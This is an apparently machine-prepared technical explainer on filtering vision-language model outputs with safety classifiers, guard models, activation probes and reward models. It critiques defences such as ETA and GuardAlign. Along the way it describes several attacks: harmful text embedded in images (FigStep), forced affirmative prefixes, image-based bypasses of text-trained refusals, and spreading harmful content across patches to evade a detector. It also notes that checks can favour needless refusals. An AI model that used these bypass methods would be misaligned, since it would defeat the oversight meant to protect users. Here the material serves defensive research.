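# Filtering vision-language model responses with safety classifiers and reward models

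## What the pipeline does and why images make it necessary

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can upload an image and ask what it shows, or how to repair an object in it. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, but the models refuse less reliably when a request includes an image. A VLM may answer a request that it would refuse as text alone. The harmful part of a request can also be in the image, while the typed question seems harmless.

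One defence leaves the VLM unchanged and adds other models around it. A safety classifier scores an input or a response for harm. A reward model scores a response by how much people, or an AI standing in for them, would prefer it. Software then uses the two scores to pass the response, block it, have the VLM rewrite it, or choose among several attempts. The VLM needs no retraining, so an operator can add the defence to a model that somebody else built. The alternative, further safety training, needs harmful examples that combine images and text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that these are much harder to collect than text alone.

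### From picture to language model

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). It is often a version of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. The connector converts the vectors to the language model's format. The converted vectors, called embeddings, go into the language model alongside the embeddings of the typed words. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the picture, the question and the tokens already written.

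*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two-stage training. In the first stage, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector on a large set of captioned images, so that the language model assigns a high probability to the right caption. In the second, they also update the language model, using images paired with instructions and reference answers. Both stages reward the model for reproducing the reference text, so neither trains it to refuse unless the data includes refusals.

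A VLM mostly inherits its refusals from the language model inside it, which learned them from text. Typed words enter as embeddings from a fixed table, with one row per token, and the original safety training covered only inputs built from those rows. Image embeddings don't come from a fixed table and can land anywhere in the embedding space. Yang and colleagues found that in one model from LLaVA, a family of open VLMs widely used in safety research, image embeddings were more than 30 times as far from word embeddings as word embeddings were from each other.

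Researchers disagree about what goes wrong next. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) argues that the usual image training fails to transfer the text safety mechanism to vision. Han et al. (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, argue that adding any image, even a blank one, shifts the model's internal representations in a consistent direction. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), which starts from the model Qwen2-VL, attributes the failure to visual signs of danger that fade from layer to layer and do not reach the region the language model associates with unsafe content. Yang and colleagues found that VLMs with a wider gap between image and word embeddings gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71, but across only a handful of models, so it is weak evidence for any particular cause.

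D'Incà and colleagues found good evidence that some of a model's safety training on text carries over to images. They took a model's average internal activation on text prompts that it refused, subtracted the average on prompts that it accepted, and called the difference a refusal direction. Then they amplified that direction while Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 processed pictures. At most layers, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, although the direction came from text alone. However, safe pictures also scored high along the direction. Subtracting the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images separated the two groups better, which suggests that something images have in common obscures the effect of the text training.

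### Swapping image embeddings for words

In *ETA* (short for Evaluating Then Aligning, which is also the name of their defence), Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) tested whether the position of the image embeddings causes the unsafe responses. They replaced each image embedding with the word embedding closest to it by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. The language model therefore received only word embeddings from its own table. A separate judge model labelled every response safe or unsafe, and the unsafe rate is the share labelled unsafe.

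They ran the test on four VLMs, using the 265 harmful requests in SPA-VL Harm and 100 drawn at random from VLSafe.

| VLM | SPA-VL Harm, original | SPA-VL Harm, replaced | VLSafe, original | VLSafe, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04% | 39.25% | 78% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75% | 24.91% | 61% | 41% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79% | 35.09% | 77% | 47% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55% | 21.51% | 15% | 7% |

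The unsafe rate fell in all eight comparisons, with the question and the model's weights unchanged. This result supports the view that embeddings far from any word's embedding help harmful requests get through.

The swap changes something else too, though. It throws away most of the picture. When Ding and colleagues decoded the replaced embeddings, a photograph of knives had become fragments of words with "weapons" repeated many times over. A model that receives this has less to build a harmful answer from, and might give fewer unsafe answers for that reason alone. (It also receives the word "weapons" in plain text, which its text training may well have taught it to react to.)

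Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, ran what amounts to a control for the lost detail. They used VLSafe, whose pictures are harmless and not needed to answer the requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.53% of the requests with the original pictures, 57.21% with noise added to them, and 56.87% with blank images. The rate fell to 5.52% when a written caption replaced the picture, and to 1.91% with the question alone. Removing the image input therefore reduced unsafe responses far more than removing the detail from it did.

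On VLSafe, therefore, lost detail probably doesn't explain the fall from 78% to 40%. The two teams used different judge models, so their absolute rates are not comparable. Lost detail could still explain the drop on SPA-VL Harm, where some questions refer to what the picture shows and the swap removed only 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 122 unsafe responses. Ding and colleagues conclude that outlying image embeddings are the primary cause of the failure, but their results show only that the embeddings contribute to it, in VLMs that are now old.

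### What newer models still let through

More recent VLMs behave differently. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten of them the same harmful intents in several forms. When the typed request was openly harmful, most of the models refused most of the time, and adding a blank or harmful picture usually changed little. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% on text alone to 76.9% with a harmful picture. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when given any image.

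The team then put the harmful content only in the image, pairing harmful pictures with one neutral question that asked for the steps of whatever activity the image showed. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the picture contained the harmful request as written words, the range was 61.7% to 100%. A model that does not refuse has not necessarily written anything dangerous, since it may have described something innocuous in the scene. Even so, the results show that these models refuse harmful requests in words, including words inside a picture, much more reliably than they refuse harm that a picture depicts.

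*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports similar results for typed requests, comparing matched prompts with and without the image. Adding the image slightly raised the violation rate of the closed models, and the increase was significant for Gemini. The open models' rate hardly changed, but their answers became short and useless. There is now less concern that adding any image will make a VLM comply with harmful requests, and filters built today deal more with harm in the image itself.

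### May this be shown, and which is better?

A safety classifier usually produces a number, and a threshold turns that number into a label of "safe" or "unsafe". Operators increasingly use guard models, which are classifiers made by training a language model or VLM to label content against a list of harm categories. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) presents a guard model that can judge the image alone, the whole request, or the response.

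Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a safe item that the classifier flags as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe item that it passes as safe. Moving the threshold to get fewer of one generally brings more of the other. (Some papers on reward models call an acceptable response "positive", which swaps the two terms.)

A reward model answers another sort of question. Its developers typically show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model to give the preferred one a higher number. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that response *a* beats response *b* depend only on the difference between their rewards *r*:

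P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Response *a* has a 73% chance of being preferred whether the two rewards are 2 and 1 or −8 and −9, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability. The training data therefore doesn't determine a zero point or a line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a raw reward as an absolute measurement.

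Ding and colleagues give the example of a picture of a crime in which someone used a car as a weapon. If one user uploads it and asks how to prevent such crimes, the VLM might write one thorough answer and one vague one. The classifier's job is to make the absolute judgment that both may be shown, and the reward model is the right tool for the relative judgment that the thorough one is better. If a second user uploads the same picture and asks how to carry out such an attack, the VLM might write two answers that both contain a workable plan. The reward model would still score one higher, but comparing the two cannot establish that neither may be shown.

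The gap matters most in best-of-N, which means drawing N candidate responses (or sentences) and keeping the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that the winner may only be the least bad of N bad options. They let the people who compare responses reject all of them, and they train the reward model on those rejections as well. The reward for "none of these" becomes the zero point, and a response above zero counts as acceptable. Most reward models aren't trained this way, so an operator who wants to use one to decide whether a response is acceptable has to choose a threshold and test it on labelled examples.

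### Four places to act

The second user's request, with the picture of the car, passes four points at which a pipeline can step in.

The first check runs before the VLM writes anything. A classifier can score the picture, the question or both, and the pipeline can then block the request or mark it for closer review. Because both users sent the same picture, a classifier needs the question as well to tell their requests apart. With only the picture, it has to flag both or pass both, and flagging both would be a false positive for the person who asked about prevention.

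The pipeline can influence a response while the model is generating it. Each token depends on the ones before it, so starting the response with a safety prefix, such as "As an AI assistant," makes a safe continuation more likely. The pipeline can also score the response sentence by sentence and redirect it before it is complete. D'Incà and colleagues also intervene during generation, by shifting the model's activations at the first token.

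A check after generation can judge the whole response. If the VLM has refused to describe the attack, the check can pass the response even though the request was harmful. If the VLM has written the plan, the pipeline can block it or have it rewritten. However, the operator has to spend compute on a full response and hold it back from the user until the check finishes.

The last possibility is to sample several candidate responses and choose one. The two verdicts work well in sequence, with the classifier removing every candidate that contains a plan and the reward model ranking the rest. If the classifier removes them all, the pipeline needs a refusal ready. The pipeline can also choose one sentence at a time, so that selection happens during generation.

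ETA (Ding and colleagues, ICLR 2025) involves all four. It first uses CLIP to compare the picture with a sentence that lists kinds of harmful content. Whatever the result, the VLM then writes an ordinary draft, and a text-only reward model scores it under instructions that stress safety. If either check finds no problem, the user gets the draft unchanged, so the question about preventing crimes can receive a normal answer despite its picture. Otherwise, ETA drops the draft and starts a new response with a safety prefix. It continues sentence by sentence, each time drawing several candidates and keeping the one that scores best on a mix of the reward and relevance to the picture. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences which rely on CLIP checks and safety prefixes, as ETA does, misjudge complex scenes, and that the prefix's influence is unstable as the response goes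 on.

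## Choosing the safety classifier

A CLIP score takes the least compute of any image check that an operator can add without training anything. The alternatives need labelled examples or more compute. Their main advantage is that they use more input: separate parts of the picture, the question, the response, or the reasoning that some VLMs write before they answer. The table lists the options in rough order of compute per request.

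| Classifier | Input | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the VLM's own activations | Picture and question, as the VLM has already encoded them | Access to the activations, labelled examples |
| CLIP score for the whole picture | Picture | A threshold |
| CLIP scores for patches | Picture, piece by piece | A threshold and a set of unsafe texts |
| Guard model before generation | Picture and question | A second large model |
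| Guard model after generation | Picture, question and response | A second large model and a finished response |
| Guard model for reasoning traces | Picture, question, reasoning and response | A second large model and time to process the longest text |

### One score for the whole picture

ETA's image check compares every picture with one fixed sentence: "The image contains unsafe/porn/violent/political/physically harmful/illegal/private content." CLIP has an image encoder, C_I, and a text encoder, C_T, which turn the picture and the sentence into vectors of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero:

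S(image) = max(cos(C_I(image), C_T(sentence)), 0)

The check flags the picture as unsafe if the score is 0.16 or higher. The score measures how well the sentence matches the picture, so 0.16 does not mean a 16% chance of harm.

Ding and colleagues tested the score on 100 random pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 100 from MM-SafetyBench, a set of image-based attacks on VLMs. They counted the COCO pictures as safe and the MM-SafetyBench pictures as unsafe. The two groups' scores separated clearly, and the team chose the threshold based on that separation.

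This was an easy test. In the version of MM-SafetyBench used in ETA's main experiments, the pictures are AI-generated, with harmful text printed underneath. If the 100 unsafe pictures were like this, they differed from the COCO photographs in much more than safety. A score that detected only artificial-looking pictures, or only printed words, could have separated the groups just as well. Real traffic includes unsafe photographs without text and harmless posters with text, and the test gives little evidence of how the score would handle either.

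Ding and colleagues also tested ETA with only its image check, omitting the check on the draft response. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm then fell from 46.04% to 12.45%. The 12.45% depends on both the image check and the rewriting, so it isn't the share of harmful images that the check misses.

On TextVQA, a set of harmless questions about writing in photographs, the check lowered accuracy from 58.20% to 55.52%. The team also reports a misevaluation rate of 4.44%, apparently the share of these questions that the check flagged. If so, nearly every flagged question that the VLM would have answered correctly got a wrong answer, since 58.20% of 4.44% is about 2.6 points and accuracy fell by 2.7.

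A whole-image score also tends to miss small details. CLIP compresses the picture into one vector, so a knife on the counter of a busy kitchen changes that vector only slightly. The sentence has a similar problem, because one text vector has to represent violence, pornography, politics and privacy at once. Zhu and colleagues found that on SPA-VL, whose pictures are more complex, the CLIP scores of safe and unsafe images overlapped, so no threshold could fully separate them.

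### Scoring the picture in patches

In response, Zhu and colleagues built GuardAlign (ICLR 2026), a defence that scores an image patch by patch. It compares every patch with 80 texts, ten for each of eight categories of unsafe content. CLIP encodes the patches and texts, and the distance between a patch and a text is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

Each patch then receives a weight, and so does each text. The patch weights add up to 1, as do the text weights within a category. The next step, optimal transport, is like moving piles of sand into holes with the least total effort. The patches are the piles, the texts are the holes, the weights are their sizes, and the matching cost is the distance that the sand has to travel. For each category *i*, a standard method called the Sinkhorn algorithm finds a cheap plan T_i, in which T_i(*m*, *n*) is the amount that moves from patch *m* to text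 *n*. A patch's score is the cost of everything that leaves it, added up over all categories:

d(*m*) = Σ_i Σ_n T_i(*m*, *n*) × (1 − cos(patch *m*, text *n* of category *i*))

A low score means that the patch is close to the unsafe texts. GuardAlign blanks out every patch that scores 0.42 or less and gives the VLM the rest of the image. It also adjusts the VLM's attention to strengthen a safety prefix.

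The paper's formula for the weights is probably missing a minus sign, which would affect anyone who implements it as written. Zhu and colleagues want a patch to weigh more if it points clearly to one category, but their formula raises the weight with entropy, which is highest for patches that match all categories equally.

The threshold also depends on how finely the software cuts the picture. The amounts that leave a patch add up to its weight, so halving the weight halves the score, and a low score counts as unsafe. Cutting the same picture into more patches makes the weights smaller, so with the formula as written, more patches fall below 0.42, whatever they show. The team found that finer cutting lowered the unsafe rate while helpfulness held steady, and credits this to closer analysis, but some of the gain could come from hiding more of the picture.

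The texts are also odd. Zhu and colleagues describe them as unsafe prompts, but most are questions about content moderation, such as "How frequently do organizations update their algorithms for detecting illegal content?" None describes a knife, a wound or a bomb. The "Physical" category, presumably short for physical harm, includes questions about lighting and image resolution. CLIP might match texts like these to a screenshot of a moderation policy at least as well as to an image of a weapon.

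Even so, the scores separated safe from unsafe patches well in the team's own comparison. The KL divergence between the two score distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and has no upper limit, was 12.49 with optimal transport and 1.12 with cosine distance. Both figures are for patches, so they support the choice of distance measure but don't show how much using patches helps. KL divergence also grows very quickly once two distributions stop overlapping, so a value eleven times higher does not mean that optimal transport makes eleven times fewer mistakes.

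### The error proof

Zhu and colleagues also give a proof, for a single patch and a single category, that optimal transport never makes more classification errors than cosine similarity. With one patch there is nothing to optimise, because all the mass starts at that patch and each text receives a fixed share. The score becomes 1 minus a weighted average of the cosine similarities, so the proof only compares a weighted average with an unweighted one.

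It measures how far each method separates safe patches from unsafe ones, relative to the noise. Let δ_n be the average difference between unsafe and safe patches in their similarity to text *n*, b_n the weight of that text, and σ the noise in each similarity. For N texts, the separations are:

weighted: Σ b_n δ_n / (σ √(Σ b_n²))

unweighted: Σ δ_n / (σ √N)

These formulas assume that the noise is equally large for every text and uncorrelated between texts. That is unlikely for ten questions on the same theme, whose similarities to a patch will probably rise and fall together.

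The proof also requires larger weights on the texts that separate the classes better, and it assumes that entropy weights typically meet this requirement. Even when they do, they can separate the classes less well than equal weights. For two texts with differences of 0.3 and 0.2, equal weights give a separation of about 0.35/σ, while putting all the weight on the better text gives only 0.30/σ.

The last step of the proof is wrong. For each method, the proof derives an upper limit on the error, equal to 4 divided by the square of the separation. According to the proof, this limit is lower for optimal transport. The last step then uses the upper limit for cosine similarity as if it were a lower limit on that method's error. But if one method errs at most 10% of the time and another at most 20%, the second could still be more accurate. The case for GuardAlign's detector therefore depends on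 experiments.

Those experiments are encouraging, but the ablation does not test patch detection by itself. On SPA-VL Harm, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 32.12% with the attention adjustment alone and 10.31% with patch detection added, compared with 16.98% for ETA. The closest test of patch detection alone is a trial on two closed models, whose attention the team could not adjust. Masking raised their SPA-VL safety scores only slightly, from 7.36 to 7.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 7.02 to 7.23 for GPT-4V, apparently on a ten-point scale.

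Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat the detector by spreading the harmful content over many patches. Under one such attack, GuardAlign's unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench was 2.15%, compared with 9.65% without an attack. Unless the two tests used different items, the attack made the system safer, so it was probably too weak to show much about how well GuardAlign would resist a determined attacker.

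### Guard models

Neither kind of CLIP check uses the question. A guard model can take both the picture and the question, so it might distinguish between the two users who upload the same picture of a car attack. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for text, images, video and audio, with versions of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The model takes the user's request and the VLM's response, writes out its reasoning, and then labels each as harmful or harmless.

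The team trained the guard on 181,000 labelled examples. Larger models received each example with its correct labels and wrote reasoning that led to them, and the guard learned to imitate this reasoning. The team then sampled several verdicts from the guard per example and kept the examples it got right only some of the time. They trained it further on these with reinforcement learning, with a reward of half a point for each correct label. The training penalised long reasoning only when both labels were correct, so that the guard would still reason at length about hard cases.

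The team compared it with its predecessor, GuardReasoner-VL, and with Llama Guard 4, Meta's multimodal guard model. The scores are average F1, in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags), and is high only when both are high.

| Guard model | Text requests | Image requests | Text responses | Responses with images |
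|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.77 | 38.76 | 60.01 | 42.73 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.03 | 76.13 | 75.83 | 63.44 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 83.75 | 91.89 | 75.29 | 70.38 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 81.99 | 92.42 | 74.98 | 70.58 |

The new guard's lead on image requests probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. Four of the five test sets in that column (VLGuard, LLaVAGuard, UnsafeBench and SPA-VL) also supplied training data. The test items may well be new to the guard, but it was trained on the same kinds of pictures, labelled under the same rules. Llama Guard 4 may have been trained on a different definition of harm, and the gap could be smaller on an independent test.

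The 3-billion-parameter version does about as well as the larger one on text and images, so an operator has little reason to use the larger one in a VLM pipeline. GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 is more than 20 points lower on responses with images than on image requests. The test sets differ, but an operator who wants to filter responses shouldn't rely on a guard's score for requests.

ProGuard, another guard for images and text, aims to detect harms that are missing from its list of categories, because a guard trained on a fixed list may let through harms the list leaves out.

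GuardTrace-VL checks a VLM's reasoning as well as its answer. Some VLMs write out their reasoning before answering, and it can contain a dangerous method even if the answer is a refusal. The classifier takes the picture, question, reasoning and answer as input. The GuardTrace-VL paper reports an average F1 of 93.10%, against 88.86% for GPT-5, on a benchmark its developers built. GPT-5 was not trained on the developers' labelling rules, so a lead of about four points is weak evidence that GuardTrace-VL is better in general. The reasoning is worth including mainly when users or other software can read it.

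### What to do with the label

After the classifier labels a request, SHIELD lets the pipeline block it, reframe it, or forward it unchanged before the VLM writes anything. The pipeline would block the question about how to carry out a car attack and could forward the one about preventing an attack. It could reframe a question in between, such as why these attacks succeed, by adding an instruction to explain the subject without giving a usable plan.

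Reframing, the middle option, makes a false positive less harmful than blocking does, because the user loses some detail instead of the whole answer. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold for reframing than for blocking. SHIELD still depends on the classifier, though, so a dangerous request labeled harmless goes through unchanged.

### Using the VLM's own activations

CASA needs no separate guard model, because it uses the VLM's internal representations to judge the request. The VLM has to encode the picture and the question anyway, so this adds very little computation. CASA requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with VLMs that an operator can reach only through a company's API.

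*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of the idea on Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. It tests linear probes rather than CASA. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

A probe's position determines what information it gets. These models usually place the picture before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so activations at the picture's positions contain nothing about the question. In an experiment, swapping one question for another did not change those activations at all. A probe needs to use the last token of the prompt, which comes after both the picture and the question.

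Zhang and colleagues compared a probe on the VLM's activations at the picture's positions with a method that takes more compute, in which the VLM processes the request a second time under a written safety policy and a probe reads the result. They set both to flag about 5% of safe requests and tested them on new pictures from two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the second pass caught more of the unsafe requests than the picture probe did (52.9% against 41.3% on VSCBench, and 55.8% against 29.9% on MSSBench). With the smaller SmolVLM2, the picture probe caught more on both benchmarks. A second pass is therefore worth trying only if the VLM is capable enough to apply the policy, and even with Qwen3-VL-8B it missed nearly half of the unsafe requests.

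Probes also transferred badly. When trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, they reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, because the unsafe items no longer reliably rank above the safe ones. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of the new benchmark's safe items, the probes caught between 6.4% and 14.4% of the unsafe ones. A probe will probably need to be trained on examples from the traffic it will filter.

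Those examples need to be split by picture, because MSSBench uses each picture with several questions. When Zhang and colleagues split the data by question, 58.5% of the records shared a picture with the training set or another part of the split, and the Qwen3-VL probe appeared to catch 88.0% of unsafe requests. When they split it by picture, the probe caught 29.9%.

### When only the combination is harmful

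Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why a classifier has to consider both the image and the text. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of spoiled food and asks how to prepare and serve the dish. The photograph is harmless, and the question would be too if the food were fresh, but here the user is asking for help with something that could make people ill. A request to describe the same photograph would be harmless.

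ETA's image score is the same for both questions, and nothing in its sentence obviously fits spoiled food. GuardAlign's detector also ignores the question, and if its masking hid the mould, the VLM might treat the dish as normal and explain how to serve it. A classifier that receives only the response text would get what looks like ordinary serving advice. The classifier therefore needs the image along with the question or the response, so the remaining options are multimodal guard models and probes on the VLM's activations.

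A classifier that takes both inputs may not use both, and the usual benchmarks can't establish whether it does. Zhang and colleagues audited five of them. A linear classifier that received only coarse colour statistics from the pictures reached an AUROC of 1.0000 on MMSafeAware, 0.9890 on VLGuard and 0.8947 on part of MOSSBench. (GuardReasoner-Omni's score on image requests includes results on VLGuard.) Colour helped little on VSCBench and MSSBench, but probes with no information about the question still reached 0.8756 to 0.8990 on new pictures. In MSSBench, each picture has the same label for every question it is paired with.

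The team tried the obvious remedy, pairing each of 198 MOSSBench pictures with a harmless question and a harmful one. The picture alone could no longer separate harmful from harmless, but a probe given the question and a blank grey image scored 0.9645, slightly above the 0.9390 of a probe at the same layer with the real picture. The result held on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 obvious danger words, so it did not depend on those words.

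Zhang and colleagues then built groups of four cases from MSSBench. Each group combines two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with two requests, one to act and one to describe. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A classifier that uses only the picture gives both requests in the hazardous scene the same score, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. The same limit applies to a classifier that uses only the text. Probes on the middle layers ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups with Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% with SmolVLM2.

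So the VLM's activations contain the necessary information from both the picture and the question, but the VLM does not need to do much to combine it. When the team encoded the picture and the question separately and gave a linear probe both sets of activations, the probe still reached 93.0% and 85.9%. Such a probe can only add a score for the picture to a score for the question. That is enough on this test because a hazardous scene paired with a request to act gets the highest total.

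For the same reason, the groups of four don't test whether a classifier can work out if a particular action is dangerous in a particular scene. For example, a user with spoiled food might ask how to throw it away safely. This is a harmless request to act in a hazardous scene, but a probe that adds two scores could easily flag it. The requests to describe also came from only eight templates, so a probe may have learned to recognise their wording.

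The results from Zhang and colleagues mean that a high F1 on VLGuard or a similar benchmark is poor evidence that a guard would succeed on cases like the spoiled food. They tested no guard models, however, so their results do not show that GuardReasoner-Omni or Llama Guard 4 would fail. With fairly little effort, an operator can test a guard on a few hundred groups built from pictures like those its users upload. Each group should include a fifth case, with a safe action in the hazardous scene, because a guard that flags every action in such a scene would block responses that help people deal with the hazard.

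## Choosing and prompting the reward model

Reward models are better suited to ranking than to absolute judgments, but ETA uses one for both. It checks the draft and later helps choose between rewritten sentences. This reward model can't process images, so Ding and colleagues had to change the text it receives.

### Training on pairs

Developers usually start with a language model or a VLM and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, give the standard training formula. For a prompt *x*, the model scores the response that people preferred, *y*_w, and the one they rejected, *y*_l. Training then lowers this loss:

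loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer *y*_w, so the loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the response people chose. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Adding a constant to both scores in a pair changes neither the loss nor the ranking, and the constant can differ between prompts because training compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a safe response 5 and an unsafe one 3 on one prompt, and gives −1 and −3 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0 would pass both responses to the first prompt and block both responses to the second, and no other threshold would classify all four correctly.

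Real reward models are probably less erratic than this because one network scores every prompt, but their training does nothing to prevent such erratic scoring. An operator who wants a fixed safety threshold therefore needs a separate calibration step. The operator collects responses like those the pipeline will handle, has people label them safe or unsafe, scores them exactly as the pipeline will, and checks how well a threshold separates the two groups. The result holds only for that reward model and input format, so changing either means calibrating again.

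### When the harm is in the picture

ETA uses ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model that takes only text. Ding and colleagues chose a text model because most reward models for VLMs at the time dealt with hallucination (describing things that aren't in the picture) and few with safety.

A text-only reward model can misrank responses when the harmful part of a request is in the image. FigStep, one of ETA's test sets, consists of pictures of harmful text on a white background, with a typed request to provide the steps. The reward model would receive the typed request and the response, but not the harmful text. Without that text, a refusal looks unhelpful and a detailed list of steps looks like a good answer. Ding and colleagues point out that the refusal can therefore score lower than the harmful response. Moving the threshold doesn't help in such a case, because the harmful response still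 has the higher score.

When ETA prompts ArmoRM, it replaces the question with a fixed instruction and presents the VLM's response as the reply. The instruction asks for a response "without any safety issues". Under its scoring rules, a response should score low if it gives instructions for harmful, sexual, violent or illegal activities, and high if it rejects the question and gives helpful advice. ETA flags the response as unsafe if the score is 0.06 or lower.

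ArmoRM scores how good the response is as a reply to that message and doesn't grade it against these rules directly, so the rules work only if they make a harmful response look like a bad reply. They seem to do so, since the scores of harmful and harmless responses on MM-SafetyBench were further apart with the instruction than with the original questions. That comparison was between whole formats, so it doesn't show which sentences in the instruction matter.

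Putting the same fixed instruction before every response also helps calibration, because the scores can no longer shift from one prompt to the next. (ArmoRM combines several objectives into one score, so the pairwise formula may not describe its training exactly, but such a shift would be a problem whatever its cause.) However, ArmoRM now scores replies without seeing the questions they answer, which is probably unlike most of its training.

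The threshold of 0.06 comes from the MM-SafetyBench scores, which are a narrow basis for it. All the requests in that benchmark are attacks, so the harmless responses were probably refusals, warnings or vague answers. A threshold that separates a refusal from a harmful plan may not be right for a long, ordinary answer about car repair. The team also reports ETA's final results on MM-SafetyBench, among other benchmarks, so those results could be somewhat inflated.

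### How much the check catches

Two of ETA's experiments used the reward check without the image check. In one, the team took requests from AdvBench, which contains only text, and made them harder by telling the model to begin with "Absolutely, here's". LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 98.85% without ETA and 2.31% with it. ETA changes a draft only if the reward check flags it, so the check must have caught at least 97.7% of the unsafe drafts.

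On SPA-VL Harm, the reward check and rewriting lowered the same model's unsafe rate from 46.04% to 13.21%, so the check caught at least 71% of the unsafe drafts. It may have caught more, since some of the drafts it caught may have stayed unsafe after rewriting. With only the image check, the unsafe rate was 12.45%, so the two checks did about equally well on these requests.

Both tests suit a text-only model. In AdvBench all the harm is in the words, and in SPA-VL most of it is. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced SPA-VL's pictures with blank ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave unsafe responses to 31.2% of the requests, compared with 38.1% with the real pictures. A response to an openly harmful question tends to be openly harmful too, so ArmoRM can recognise it without the picture. In Ji and colleagues' own dataset, BeaverTails-V, the picture matters much more to a newer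 VLM. Qwen2-VL-7B's unsafe rate was 8.3% with blank pictures and 41.2% with the real ones, so a dataset like this would be a better test of a text-only check.

### What is lost with the question

ArmoRM receives neither the image nor the question, so it can't detect responses that are dangerous only in context, such as serving suggestions for spoiled food.

Hiding the question from ArmoRM can also produce false positives. A response that explains how a common household poison works could be an answer to a worried parent or to a would-be poisoner, and ArmoRM has to give it the same score in either case.

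ETA's check also can't measure whether a response is relevant or correct. The instruction favours a response that rejects the question, whatever it was, so the check won't detect a refusal to help with something harmless. This does little damage when ETA checks the draft, because the VLM had already refused. It could do more when ETA uses the same score to choose between candidates, since a needless refusal might score higher than a useful answer.

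### Short answers and long ones

According to ETA's instruction, a response of only a word, a number or a phrase will also get a high score. This protects ETA's results on benchmarks such as TextVQA, where the correct answer may be just the name on a sign, but has little to do with safety. Without this rule, a preference model might well rate such a short reply poorly, and the check would then flag it.

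With only the reward check active, ETA misjudged 1.76% of TextVQA's harmless questions, compared with 4.44% for the image check alone, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell by only 0.63 points. But the reward check's instruction favours the kind of answer that TextVQA calls for, so this result is weak evidence of how often the check would flag a page of harmless advice.

Ding and colleagues give one example of a long answer that passed, a five-point list on preventing attacks like the one in the picture of the car. They also compared answers on SPA-VL Help, where GPT-4-Turbo rated ETA's answer at least as helpful as the plain VLM's in 96.6% of cases. But that test used the full system, which changes a draft only if both checks flag it, so the image check could have prevented many of the reward check's mistakes from reaching the user.

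Short answers can also be dangerous. If someone photographs spoiled food and asks whether it is safe to eat, "Yes" is a harmful response, but it would probably score highly under ETA's instruction because of the sentence about short answers. An operator whose users ask questions like this should remove that sentence and recalibrate the threshold.

A judge prompt in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers over-refusal, which ETA's instruction does not. The judge, a model that can process images, receives the image, the question and a label that marks the image as benign, risky or ambiguous. It must give a low score to a generic refusal of a benign request and to a helpful answer to a risky one. It must also assess whether the response is specific to the question.

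The prompt was written for evaluation, where a label and a reference answer are available. A live pipeline would have no reference answer, and the label would have to come from the safety classifier. If the classifier marked a dangerous image as benign, the judge might prefer the harmful answer to the refusal. Anyone who adapts the prompt should test it with some deliberately wrong labels.

### A separate cost model

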